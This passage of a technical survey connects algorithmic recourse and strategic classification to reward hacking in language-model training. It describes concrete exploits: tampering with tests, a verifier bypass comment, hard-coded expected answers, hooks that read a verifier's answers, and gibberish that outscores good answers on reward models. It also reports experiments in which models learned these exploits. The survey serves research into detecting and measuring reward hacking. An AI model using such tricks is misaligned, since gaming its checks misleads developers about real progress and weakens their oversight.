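where Y = 1 is the good outcome, x the person's current features and γ the required confidence. The model's decision appears nowhere in this problem. The method recommends only changes to causes of Y, because any other change has a cost and cannot raise the probability.

Improvement can still lead to acceptance. If the model predicts accurately after people have acted, a person who improves with probability γ is accepted with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. For example, if γ is 95% and t is 50%, the probability of acceptance is at least 90%.

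König and colleagues tested this in simulations, where they knew the true causes. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from signs of skill, such as the number of contributions on GitHub. Ordinary recourse methods advised applicants only to work on their GitHub profiles, which got them accepted but left them unqualified. In all three simulations where gaming was worthwhile, ordinary methods improved almost nobody. The new method reliably led to improvement, but following its advice, such as earning a degree, took more effort.

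In a fourth simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. The standard causal method still improved only about half of the people who followed its advice, because its least-cost search stopped once the predicted probability reached 50%.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, apply the causal test to a whole scoring rule f. They define the improvement it produces as

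I(f) = average quality after people respond to f − average quality before

and say that the rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming if it is not. They consider an employer who favours applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, the extra contributions are improvement. If better programmers merely contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming. Past data on skill and contributions may look the same either way.

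### How much of a gain is real

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, provide a model that puts numbers on the distinction, although they do not use it in quite this way. A lender scores people by w · x. Each person takes the action a that maximises the rise in their score minus a cost:

wᵀG_xᵀa − (1/κ) · aᵀCa

The matrix C sets the cost of each change, and a larger κ makes every change easier. G_x describes how actions spread from one feature to others, so that the features change by G_xᵀa. A separate term, G_yᵀa, gives the change in true quality, which the person ignores. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives G_x w − (2/κ)Ca = 0, and so

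a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G_x w

Take an essay with two features, knowledge and polish. The score counts them equally, so w = (1, 1). Knowledge is four times as costly to raise, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Neither feature affects the other, which makes G_x the identity matrix. Only knowledge contributes to quality, so G_y = (1, 0). The best response is then

a* = (κ/2) · (1/4, 1) = (0.125κ, 0.5κ)

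The score rises by 0.625κ and quality by 0.125κ, so a fifth of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. The table shows how this share depends on the costs, the weights and the side effects.

| Version of the example | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.625κ | 0.125κ | 20% |
| Knowledge costs no more than polish | κ | 0.5κ | 50% |
| The score ignores polish | 0.125κ | 0.125κ | 100% |
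| Each point of knowledge also adds a point of polish | κ | 0.25κ | 25% |
| The score ignores knowledge, but the two are cheaper to raise together | 0.67κ | 0.17κ | 25% |

The last row, where the off-diagonal entries of C are −1, illustrates a point from Miller and colleagues. A rule that rewards only a feature with no effect on quality can still encourage improvement, if the easiest way to raise that feature involves also raising a real cause of quality. So knowing which features a reward uses is not enough to tell whether it encourages gaming.

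The original version also shows a weakness in their definition. Quality rises, so I(f) is positive and the rule counts as encouraging improvement, even though four-fifths of the score increase reflects no gain in quality. The share that does reflect a gain in quality is more informative than the sign of I(f), provided that score and quality use the same units. It also matches a measure that Leemann and colleagues propose, the fraction of a change that lies in features relevant to the true outcome.

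In this model, κ affects the size of the response but not its mix of improvement and gaming. Avasarala and colleagues also solve the version in which a person raises their score by a fixed amount at the lowest cost. Raising the essay's score by one point takes 0.2 points of knowledge and 0.8 of polish, so one-fifth of the change is again real improvement.

Gaming also doesn't displace honest work here, since the gain in knowledge is 0.125κ whether or not the score rewards polish. But a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the exploit on the hard coding prompt displaced honest work.

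Avasarala and colleagues tested their model on simulated loan applications and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The lender repeatedly retrained on people who had responded to its last rule. The easier it was for people to change their features, the worse an ordinary predictor did relative to predictors that allowed for these responses. Side effects were also large, with credit limits moving substantially because of changes to other features even when nobody could change the limits directly.

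They conclude that accounting for causes reduces the incentive to game. Their results support this only indirectly, because they report prediction losses and the sizes of changes but not how much of each gain was real. They estimate the causal effects using regressions based on an assumed causal graph. For the Taiwanese customers, "true" quality is a probability estimated from their features by logistic regression.

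A change that looks sufficient can also fail because of its side effects. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant whose gap is 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by half of any extra income, the applicant needs 1 unit more, and if spending rises by as much as income does, no pay rise is enough.

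Plečko and colleagues also point out that more than one thing changes between a first attempt and a second. A student who resits a failed exam after going to office hours will also have slept differently and be under different stress. Two samples from a language model also differ by chance, so one better answer after training is weak evidence that the training improved anything. A fair test compares averages over many samples.

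### When a score can bring out honest effort

The essay example assumes a fixed scoring rule. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator who sees only results can choose a rule that leads people to put in the intended effort.

They imagine a student who divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone, but matching an hour of study on both takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If the two marks count equally, studying is therefore the best use of time. With no diminishing returns, this holds as long as neither mark counts for more than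 two-thirds of the grade.

If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, this student could match the marks from an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying combined. The student would then have no reason to study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce one kind of effort if and only if no mix of other efforts matches it on every measured feature for less total effort. If some rule that rewards higher feature values works, a weighted sum of the features also works, and an algorithm can find the weights efficiently. The student's effort budget and the rate of diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

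A coding model might earn reward both for passing tests and for a reviewer's rating. Special-casing the tests raises only the test score, and writing confident comments raises only the rating, so honest work could earn more reward by raising both. But if a low-effort trick raised every measure, such as overwriting the final grade, no way of weighting the measures would discourage it. The developer would have to measure something else or remove the opportunity to use the trick.

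Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a student who always wants a higher score, which fits reinforcement learning because training always favors higher scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who want a reasonably high chance of passing, which fits less well. But it also allows for people who do not fully know the rule or the causal relations, which is closer to the position of a policy that learns only from sampled scores.

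The evaluator in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model already knows which effort is worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that designers need such knowledge. A procedure that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly report that none exists, could also be used to identify causes. To learn which of two linked variables, X and Y, causes the other, a researcher could name Y as the quality to improve and make X the only thing that people can change. X causes Y if the procedure finds a rule, and Y causes X if it reports that none exists. Repeating this for every linked pair would give the direction of every causal link, which generally cannot be determined from observation alone.

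The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Good incentives are still possible, and designers can look for them by running experiments or using what they already know. But they cannot expect a general procedure to extract them from past data alone.

Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for cost functions that assign higher costs to greater improvements. KL divergence is not one of these, because it penalises rare behaviour regardless of what that behaviour achieves.

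### Definitions from reinforcement learning

Research on reward hacking usually compares whole policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. The essay score is hackable in this sense because a writer can trade one point of knowledge for two points of polish, which raises the score by one point and lowers quality by one. The least-cost response does not make this trade.

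Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost no practical proxy meets either condition. Their definition of hackability is therefore useful as a general warning about rewards, but it can't be used to predict which proxies will cause trouble in training.

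*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting point, the reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

The essay example produces this result if each point of polish lowers quality by half a point, perhaps because polish hides gaps in the argument. If knowledge and polish vary independently and by the same amount in the reference policy's essays, score and quality still have a positive correlation of 0.32. The best response stays the same because the score has not changed, but quality now changes by 0.125κ − 0.25κ, a fall of 0.125κ. Quality falls despite the positive correlation because the correlation reflects only the existing variation in the essays, while optimisation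 changes polish more than knowledge because polish is easier to change.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, based on χ² divergence, which rises much faster than KL divergence for rare behaviour. When a behaviour with probability p becomes certain, the χ² divergence is at least 1/p − 1. This minimum is 99 for a behaviour seen once in 100 attempts and 9,999 for one seen once in 10,000, compared with 4.6 and 9.2 nats of KL divergence.

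Both definitions require the true reward to fall, so they exclude the original essay, where quality rises slightly and the score rises five times as much. This mismatch is still a serious error for a developer who relies on the score to measure progress.

### Three hard cases

The criteria give the same result for a model that does no work and overwrites its grade, but different results for less blatant behaviour, as these invented cases show.

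| Case | Does the output deserve approval? | Did the change improve it? | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer answer that is slightly better | Yes, compared with the shorter one | Yes, but by less than the score rose | No |
| Correct code that also tampers with its tests | Yes, if only the code counts | The code did, the tampering did not | Only if intact tests count |
| Flattery that users like | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal |

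Suppose two extra paragraphs raise an answer's score by 1 point but are worth only 0.1 points to readers. Preferring the longer answer is correct, so it is not an error by Freiesleben's standard. Miller and colleagues' definition also counts the change as improvement, although only a tenth of the score gain reflects value to readers. König and colleagues' method would keep the useful sentences and leave out the padding.

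Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, the reward cannot bring out informative answers if padding raises every measured feature as much as information does, with less effort. Answers could then keep getting longer until the length makes them worse. That would be reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues describe it, and it would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition once quality fell below the reference policy's.

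Test tampering can make no difference in a single attempt and still raise the pass rate across many. Suppose a model's honest fixes pass the tests 70% of the time, and it then learns to overwrite any test that might fail, which brings the pass rate to 100%. When a fix is correct, the tampering makes no difference because the code would have passed anyway. Over all attempts, the tampering raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points without increasing the share of correct code, so the whole rise is gaming even though most of the code is good.

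A reviewer who checks only whether the final code works would miss the tampering in seven attempts out of ten. Training can also reinforce the tampering in those seven, since it makes every part of a successful attempt more likely. If the designers value an intact test suite, as they probably should, tampering lowers the true reward even when the code is right. Comparing attempts with and without write access to the tests would measure the effect of tampering directly.

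Flattery is the hardest case because the dispute is about the goal. An assistant might add a compliment to otherwise unchanged feedback on an essay and get higher ratings from users. This is improvement if the designers want users to enjoy the conversation, but if they want better essays, it is gaming unless the encouragement leads people to revise more. If praise replaces criticism that a writer needed, the essays may get worse, which would be reward hacking under the stricter definitions too.

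No causal method can choose between these goals. König and colleagues list a vaguely defined target as an open problem for their approach, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no correct label because experts disagree. Designers have to decide what the score is for before anyone can test whether a behaviour games it.

That decision also reflects whose interests count. Miller and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" usually mean good or bad for whoever runs the system. König and colleagues allow that gaming may be justified when a predictor does something morally questionable, so an applicant may be justified in gaming an unfair credit score. Similarly, users who enjoy an assistant's praise may disagree with its developer about what the assistant is for.

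### Strategic classification

All this may seem to be an existing field under a new name. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a game in which an evaluator publishes a rule and people then change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. The evaluator wants a rule that stays accurate after they respond. In Miller and colleagues' notation, a person chooses the action that maximises

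f(x + a) − c(a; x)

If f is the average proxy reward and c is β times the KL divergence, this is the usual training objective.

The objection is right about the mathematics. Miller and colleagues even based their description of the available actions on Ustun and colleagues' work on recourse. The distinction between gaming and improvement is not specific to recourse either. Most recourse methods do not account for it, and Kleinberg and Raghavan developed it in response to earlier work on strategic behaviour that treated every response as undesirable.

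Avasarala and colleagues describe strategic classification as the design of rules that resist manipulation, and recourse as instructions for changing a decision. A recourse tool treats the rule as fixed and searches for ways to change the outcome. Applied to a reward, it would give developers a list of specific behaviours to inspect.

Searching for low-effort ways to raise the score also requires less causal knowledge at the start than designing a reward that brings out honest work. To design such a reward, developers need to know which features of an output make it better. They can run the search with only the reward, a measure of effort and a set of possible changes. They would then need to work out cause and effect only for the changes the search returns, and they could test those one at a time.

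## Which exploits a policy can reach

A search for exploits needs a set of changes that the policy could make. In algorithmic recourse, some changes are impossible for an applicant, such as becoming younger. A language model could in principle write any text, so whether it can reach an exploit depends on how often it would produce one and how many attempts training makes. Developers can measure that frequency by sampling if the exploit is common. A recent method for rare exploits gave estimates up to 100,000 times too low, although the trend in those estimates may still provide a warning.

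### Proving that recourse is impossible

Ustun and colleagues could prove that an applicant had no recourse, but only if the lender's model was linear. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, extended such proofs to any model whose features take a limited number of values. They begin by listing the applicant's reachable set,

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

which contains every profile that the applicant could attain through the actions in A(x). They then run the model on each profile, with three possible results:

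- Yes: the model approves at least one reachable profile.
- No: the list is complete, and the model refuses every profile on it.
- Abstain: the list is incomplete, and the model has refused every profile so far.

In the smallest example, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both facts can change from no to yes but never back, so someone with a yes for both can't reach any other profile. The most accurate model denies loans to everyone with that profile, which leaves 42 people without recourse, including 15 who would have repaid.

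A solver builds the list by finding the smallest available action, ruling it out and searching again until none remain. In data on 5,842 applicants for home-equity credit, 31% of the people a random forest refused had no recourse. The figure was 22% for XGBoost, another tree-based method that was about equally accurate.

On the same XGBoost model, an existing recourse tool, DiCE, recommended impossible changes to 42% of the refused applicants and found nothing for another 21% who had a way to get approved. Kothari and colleagues call the first failure a loophole and the second a blindspot. A search for exploits can also fail in both ways, by proposing exploits the policy can't reach or by missing ones it can.

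The procedure can also test for gaming. If an auditor lists only manipulations, such as changes to features with no bearing on the true outcome, a Yes proves that people can game the model. But the answer is reliable only if the list is accurate. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) selected models for detecting bots on Twitter. When they used a simplified description of how accounts could change, the selected model seemed impossible to game. Under the full description, bots could game 57% of its predictions.

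### The same certificate for an exploit

For a policy, x is a prompt and the reachable set is the set of outputs the policy can produce. One example is enough to prove that the policy can reach an exploit, but proving that it can't requires checking every output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), there are 10^10,000 possible answers of 2,000 tokens.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out a more basic obstacle. A language model's last step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text that the generation rules allow also has a positive probability. If any such text is an exploit, then strictly speaking the policy can always reach one.

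The environment can still impose hard limits. Without a network connection, no command could have downloaded the published fix in the Qwen case, however often the model tried. The Qwen Team's command filter doesn't guarantee this, because some other command might work. An auditor would therefore have to abstain.

Where no hard limit applies, Wu and colleagues use a threshold. They count a question as accessible if the model's probability s of answering it correctly exceeds some small number ε. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

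1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The formula also applies to exploits. One that appears in 1 in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 100,000.

Showing that an exploit is rare takes many samples. Cheon and colleagues replace the certificate with a statistical test. Claiming with 95% confidence that a rate is below τ then requires more than ln(0.05)/ln(1 − τ) samples, even if none of them succeeds. That is about 300 samples for a rate of 1% and 3 million for one in a million.

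Training can also bring rare behaviour within reach, though researchers disagree about how often it does. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly made existing successes more reliable. One small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model had failed in at least 1,000 attempts each, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model that had not fully solved any task in one family, despite 128 attempts at each, solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages.

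One explanation, from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that training improves steps the model can already do, and the model then combines them into solutions it could not produce before. These results concern honest solutions, but a model could learn an exploit with several steps in the same way. Never seeing an exploit before training is therefore weaker evidence that the policy can't reach it than a No from Kothari and colleagues' procedure.

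### Three measures of distance

One measure of how far an exploit is from a policy is its probability under that policy. If the policy shows a behaviour with probability p, any policy that always shows it has a KL divergence of at least −ln p nats from the original. Someone comparing two programs might instead count the edits between them, or estimate how much work the exploit would take a person.

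EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a library of coding problems with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier skips all its tests if the submitted code contains the text BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK, so a program can pass by including it as a comment. The three measures give very different pictures of this exploit:

- Edits: one extra line of 27 characters.
- KL divergence: roughly 7 to 9 nats. EleutherAI saw this exploit once when it tested a barely trained model, in about 10,000 attempts at problems of all types. One sighting is weak evidence, so the true figure could lie outside this range.
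- Human effort: perhaps a minute, for a programmer who knows about the flaw.

Each problem included a hint that revealed its flaw. Without the hint, the edit would be the same, but the model would have to guess the phrase. If the phrase had six tokens and the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each, the negative log-probability of guessing the whole phrase would be 41 nats.

The measures can also rank exploits differently. The table adds two more exploits from the same library and ranks all three from nearest (1) to farthest (3).

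| Exploit | Edits | KL divergence | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the bypass comment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace the solution with a list of the expected test answers | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Add a hook that reads the expected answers from the running verifier | 2 | 3 | 3 |

EleutherAI did not make this comparison, and the ranks for edits and effort are rough judgements. The ranks for KL divergence are based on how EleutherAI's models behaved. Hard-coded answers often came from poor code rather than an intention to cheat. The hook uses an obscure feature of Python and appeared only later in training. Only 16 problems allowed the hook, so its last place is uncertain.

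Of the three, KL divergence matters most for training because it determines both the penalty and how often training samples the behaviour. An auditor who searched in order of edits would examine the hard-coded answers last, although a policy would probably produce them first.

### High rewards for gibberish

Some exploits are far from anything a policy would normally write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense that a leading reward model scored higher than good answers.

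One method adds a scrambling step to ordinary reinforcement learning. An attacking language model writes an answer to a prompt, a fixed rule replaces the answer's tokens with others, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. The attacker then trains on those scores, with no KL penalty. In one version, the rule is a random permutation of the vocabulary. In another, the token IDs stay the same, but the reward model's vocabulary assigns them different text.

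The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained the attackers on 10,000 real user prompts and tested them on 100 others, with eight answers to each. They used answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison.

| Text | Average reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | |
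| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Permuted answers before training | −18.2 | 1% |
| Permuted answers after training | 43.8 | 100% |
| Answers in the other vocabulary after training | 33.6 | 98% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's answer outscored GPT-5's, although it consisted of repeated fragments such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with punctuation and several languages. The two attacks outscored GPT-5's answers 93% and 98% of the time on a second reward model, based on Qwen.

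Random tokens score low, so the reward model does not simply favour strange text. The attackers had to find particular patterns. Scrambling made this much easier because their answers were gibberish from the start, so they could be trained by comparing better gibberish with worse. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text and would almost never sample gibberish to reinforce. Moving towards gibberish would probably also lower its reward at first, because most gibberish scores far below a good answer.

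Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated what such an output would cost. They searched directly for token sequences that another reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. Under the language model Llama 2-chat, the best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it for 1% of answers would cost

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.4 nats

and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. For the same cost, a policy could restrict itself to roughly the best 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary answers.

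That sequence was 133 tokens long, so it required a move of about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a full 2,048-token answer from Zhang and colleagues' attack would require about 20,000 nats. The real figure may be much lower, because the attack's answers are repetitive and language models predict repetition well. But with a β of 0.1, the extra 26 points of reward from the permutation attack would justify a move of only about 260 nats. For an ordinary training run, this gibberish is probably a loophole in Kothari and colleagues' sense, a change that would succeed but that the policy cannot make in practice.

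A KL penalty gives less protection when rewards can be extremely large. If Kwa and colleagues' sequence had a reward of a million, using it once in 10,000 answers would raise the average reward by 100 and add only 0.13 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than exponentially. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 avoids this problem.

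### Estimating the frequency of a rare exploit

An exploit can be too rare to appear in a test and still appear many times in a long training run. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* why ordinary sampling fails to estimate such low rates. If a test is too small to catch a behaviour, the estimated rate is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

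Importance sampling avoids this by drawing outputs from a different model, q, that shows the behaviour more often. It corrects for the substitution by weighting each output y by how much likelier it is under the original model, p:

estimated rate = average over samples from q of [p(y)/q(y)] × E(y)

where E(y) is 1 if the output is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose q writes a certain exploit in one attempt out of 10 and p writes it in one out of a million. Each sighting then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵, and since a tenth of the samples are sightings, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. Only a few dozen samples are needed to see the exploit at all.

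The estimate is correct on average if q can produce everything that p can. But if q rarely produces the kind of exploit that p produces most often, most sets of samples will miss it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built q by altering the original model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates of the probability of harmful answers matched those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They worked with single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

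They also found that a small rewording of one harmful request raised the estimated rate at which the model Phi-4 gave harmful answers from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. If exploits are equally sensitive to wording, the rate measured on one prompt may be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Training uses many prompts, so the prompts that most easily elicit an exploit matter most. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate to such prompts from a small test. They measure the probability p of a bad output for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of 10. They studied behaviour such as giving instructions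 for dangerous chemicals, and nobody appears to have tested the method on exploits in training.

### Reasoning interpolation

EleutherAI applied importance sampling directly to exploits, using GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of some exploit types, kept other types for testing, and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

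To estimate how often each checkpoint would use an exploit, they needed reasoning that led to exploits but still resembled the model's own. Their technique, reasoning interpolation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune another copy of the model, the donor, on problems paired with exploits, leaving out any reasoning.
2. Have the donor solve problems with reasoning, and keep the reasoning that leads to exploits.
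3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the checkpoint as if it had written them, and let it continue.

The estimate is the proportion that end in exploits, weighted by how likely the checkpoint was to write those words itself. The donor's reasoning seemed fairly natural for the model. At the first checkpoint, the donor's five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude. The donor's openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

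Even so, the early estimates were from about 60 to about 100,000 times too low.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

An error of this size could make a dangerous run look safe. At checkpoint 1, the estimated rate is 0.003 exploits per million attempts and the measured rate is 290. The corresponding costs are 19.6 and 8.1 nats. The later estimates were noisy too, since the one at checkpoint 100 was 110%, which is impossible.

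The early estimates missed how most exploits happened. The researchers checked the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 successful exploits contained no such word, compared with only 32 of 192 by checkpoint 44. This check can miss a plan expressed in other terms, but EleutherAI interprets the early exploits as mostly accidents, in which innocent reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the verifier. Prefixes that stated an intention to cheat could not represent these accidents, so the search missed exploits that the model was already producing, which is a blindspot in Kothari and colleagues' sense.

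The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether each exploit type would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. Six of the 16 cases did, and all six had higher slopes than the other ten, giving an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.50. The AUC was 0.82 when the same method used a donor from another model family, and 0.52 with Claude's prefixes.

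Tracking the probability of example exploits with no reasoning before them scored only 0.45. One likely reason is that the same exploit can be written in many different ways, so the probability of one text can be a poor guide to how likely the behaviour is. A trend may also help, because Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the initial rate is not enough to predict when an exploit takes over.

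EleutherAI itself considers the prediction task too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the method mostly had to distinguish models trained on exploits from models that were not. The researchers also knew every exploit type in advance and had examples to train the donor on, whereas a real run may produce exploits that nobody has thought of.

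The study did not use reinforcement learning either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the group's earlier attempt to use it, in which Qwen 3 models learned exploits very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for some. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b both succeeded about 35% of the time when asked to find exploits of types they had not trained on. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits about 25% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%.

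## Counterfactual tests of reward models

Researchers test what a reward model rewards by editing a response and checking whether its score changes. These tests have found many behaviours that reward models score too highly. Few researchers have then trained a policy on the same reward to see whether it learns those behaviours. In one experiment that did include this training, padding increased a lot in one policy and only slightly in another.

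### Editing one attribute at a time

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) applies counterfactual explanations to reward models. A reward of 2.4 has no meaning on its own, so there is no fixed pass mark as there is in lending. The paper therefore uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. In recourse terms, the lower-scoring response is the refused applicant, and the other response's score is the pass mark. An edit that reverses the order of the two is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual.

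They chose 15 attributes in advance, including harmlessness, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a response and then rewrote the response around them, to make the lower-scoring response better or the higher-scoring one worse. The share of pairs whose order is reversed by edits to an attribute shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute. In 69% of pairs from short conversations about harmful requests, each response had at least one edit that reversed the order, compared with 22% for random edits by GPT-4o.

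One prompt concerned betting on dog fights. A small reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, sensibly scored an evasive answer above one that engaged with the request. But the evasive answer's score rose when an edit made it disrespectful to the user. Adding details about how to spot a winning dog raised the other answer's score, in one case above the evasive answer's. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also gave higher scores to disrespectful edits.

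A search for exploits needs to find edits like these, which raise the score but lower the quality. Many of the other reversals are not faults in the reward model, because GPT-4o was told to improve the weaker response. Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so nobody knows whether one would have learned to be rude. They measured the size of an edit by the words changed and the shift in meaning, and neither measure shows how far, in nats, a policy would have to move to produce the edit.

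When GPT-4o rewrites a response to make it more assertive, it might also fix a clumsy sentence, and the reward model might be responding to that fix. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. Suppose that any rewrite adds 0.3 to the score by tidying the prose, and that an assertive tone adds 0.2. An assertive rewrite then scores 0.5 higher than the original. A second rewrite that removes the assertive tone keeps the tidier prose, so the two rewrites differ by only 0.2. This estimate is exact only if the second rewrite does no further tidying. The method estimates effects on scores and doesn't test whether training would teach a policy the same tone.

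### Explanations that pass two tests

Fixed attributes can only confirm or rule out what a researcher has already thought of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose its own explanations. This explainer reads a prompt and two scored responses, then lists behaviours that might account for the gap, such as using bullet points. Each proposed behaviour m goes through two tests:

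- Add: another language model puts m into the lower-scoring response, y_L. The score should rise, so r(y_L with m) > r(y_L).
- Remove: the same editor takes m out of the higher-scoring response, y_H. The score should fall, so r(y_H without m) < r(y_H).

Before the editor changes a response, a language model marks up to five short phrases in it that relate to the behaviour. The editor makes its changes around those phrases, with instructions to alter as little else as possible and, when adding a behaviour, not to correct mistakes.

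RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong responses to a prompt to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The higher-scoring response worked through numbered steps to reach 24, while the other stated 4 without steps and claimed 95% confidence. Removing the steps from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the other raised its score by 1.3. This reward model appears to reward showing steps even when the answer is wrong.

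The explainer first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of responses. He and colleagues then had it propose explanations for 4,000 pairs and ran both tests on each proposal. They used the results to train it further with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. The preferred outputs were explanations that had passed both tests.

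The table shows how often explanations passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. For the contrastive method, GPT-4o chose three of Jiang and colleagues' attributes for each pair. The explainer is the version based on Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer, first stage only | Explainer, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
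| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, since the first stage alone did no better than GPT-4o. A score only has to move in the right direction, by any amount, so edits that pushed scores up or down at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. Compared with that rate, 48.4% is only a moderate success, and the contrastive method did no better than chance. He and colleagues also rewrite only once in each direction, so some of the passes may come from side effects of the editing.

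The size of the change in score matters as much as its direction for predicting exploits. In the published examples, one added behaviour raised the score by 0.3 and another by 5.7, and both count as a pass. In training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the first gain would offset the penalty for 3 nats of divergence from the reference policy, and the second would offset the penalty for 57.

### Six biases and a repair

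To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had ranked the pair differently from a human. The human ranking is the outside standard needed to tell gaming from improvement. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations into six biases. The table illustrates the biases with edits to one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", to a question about a model that previously scored 68%.

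| Bias | Edit to the answer |
|---|---|
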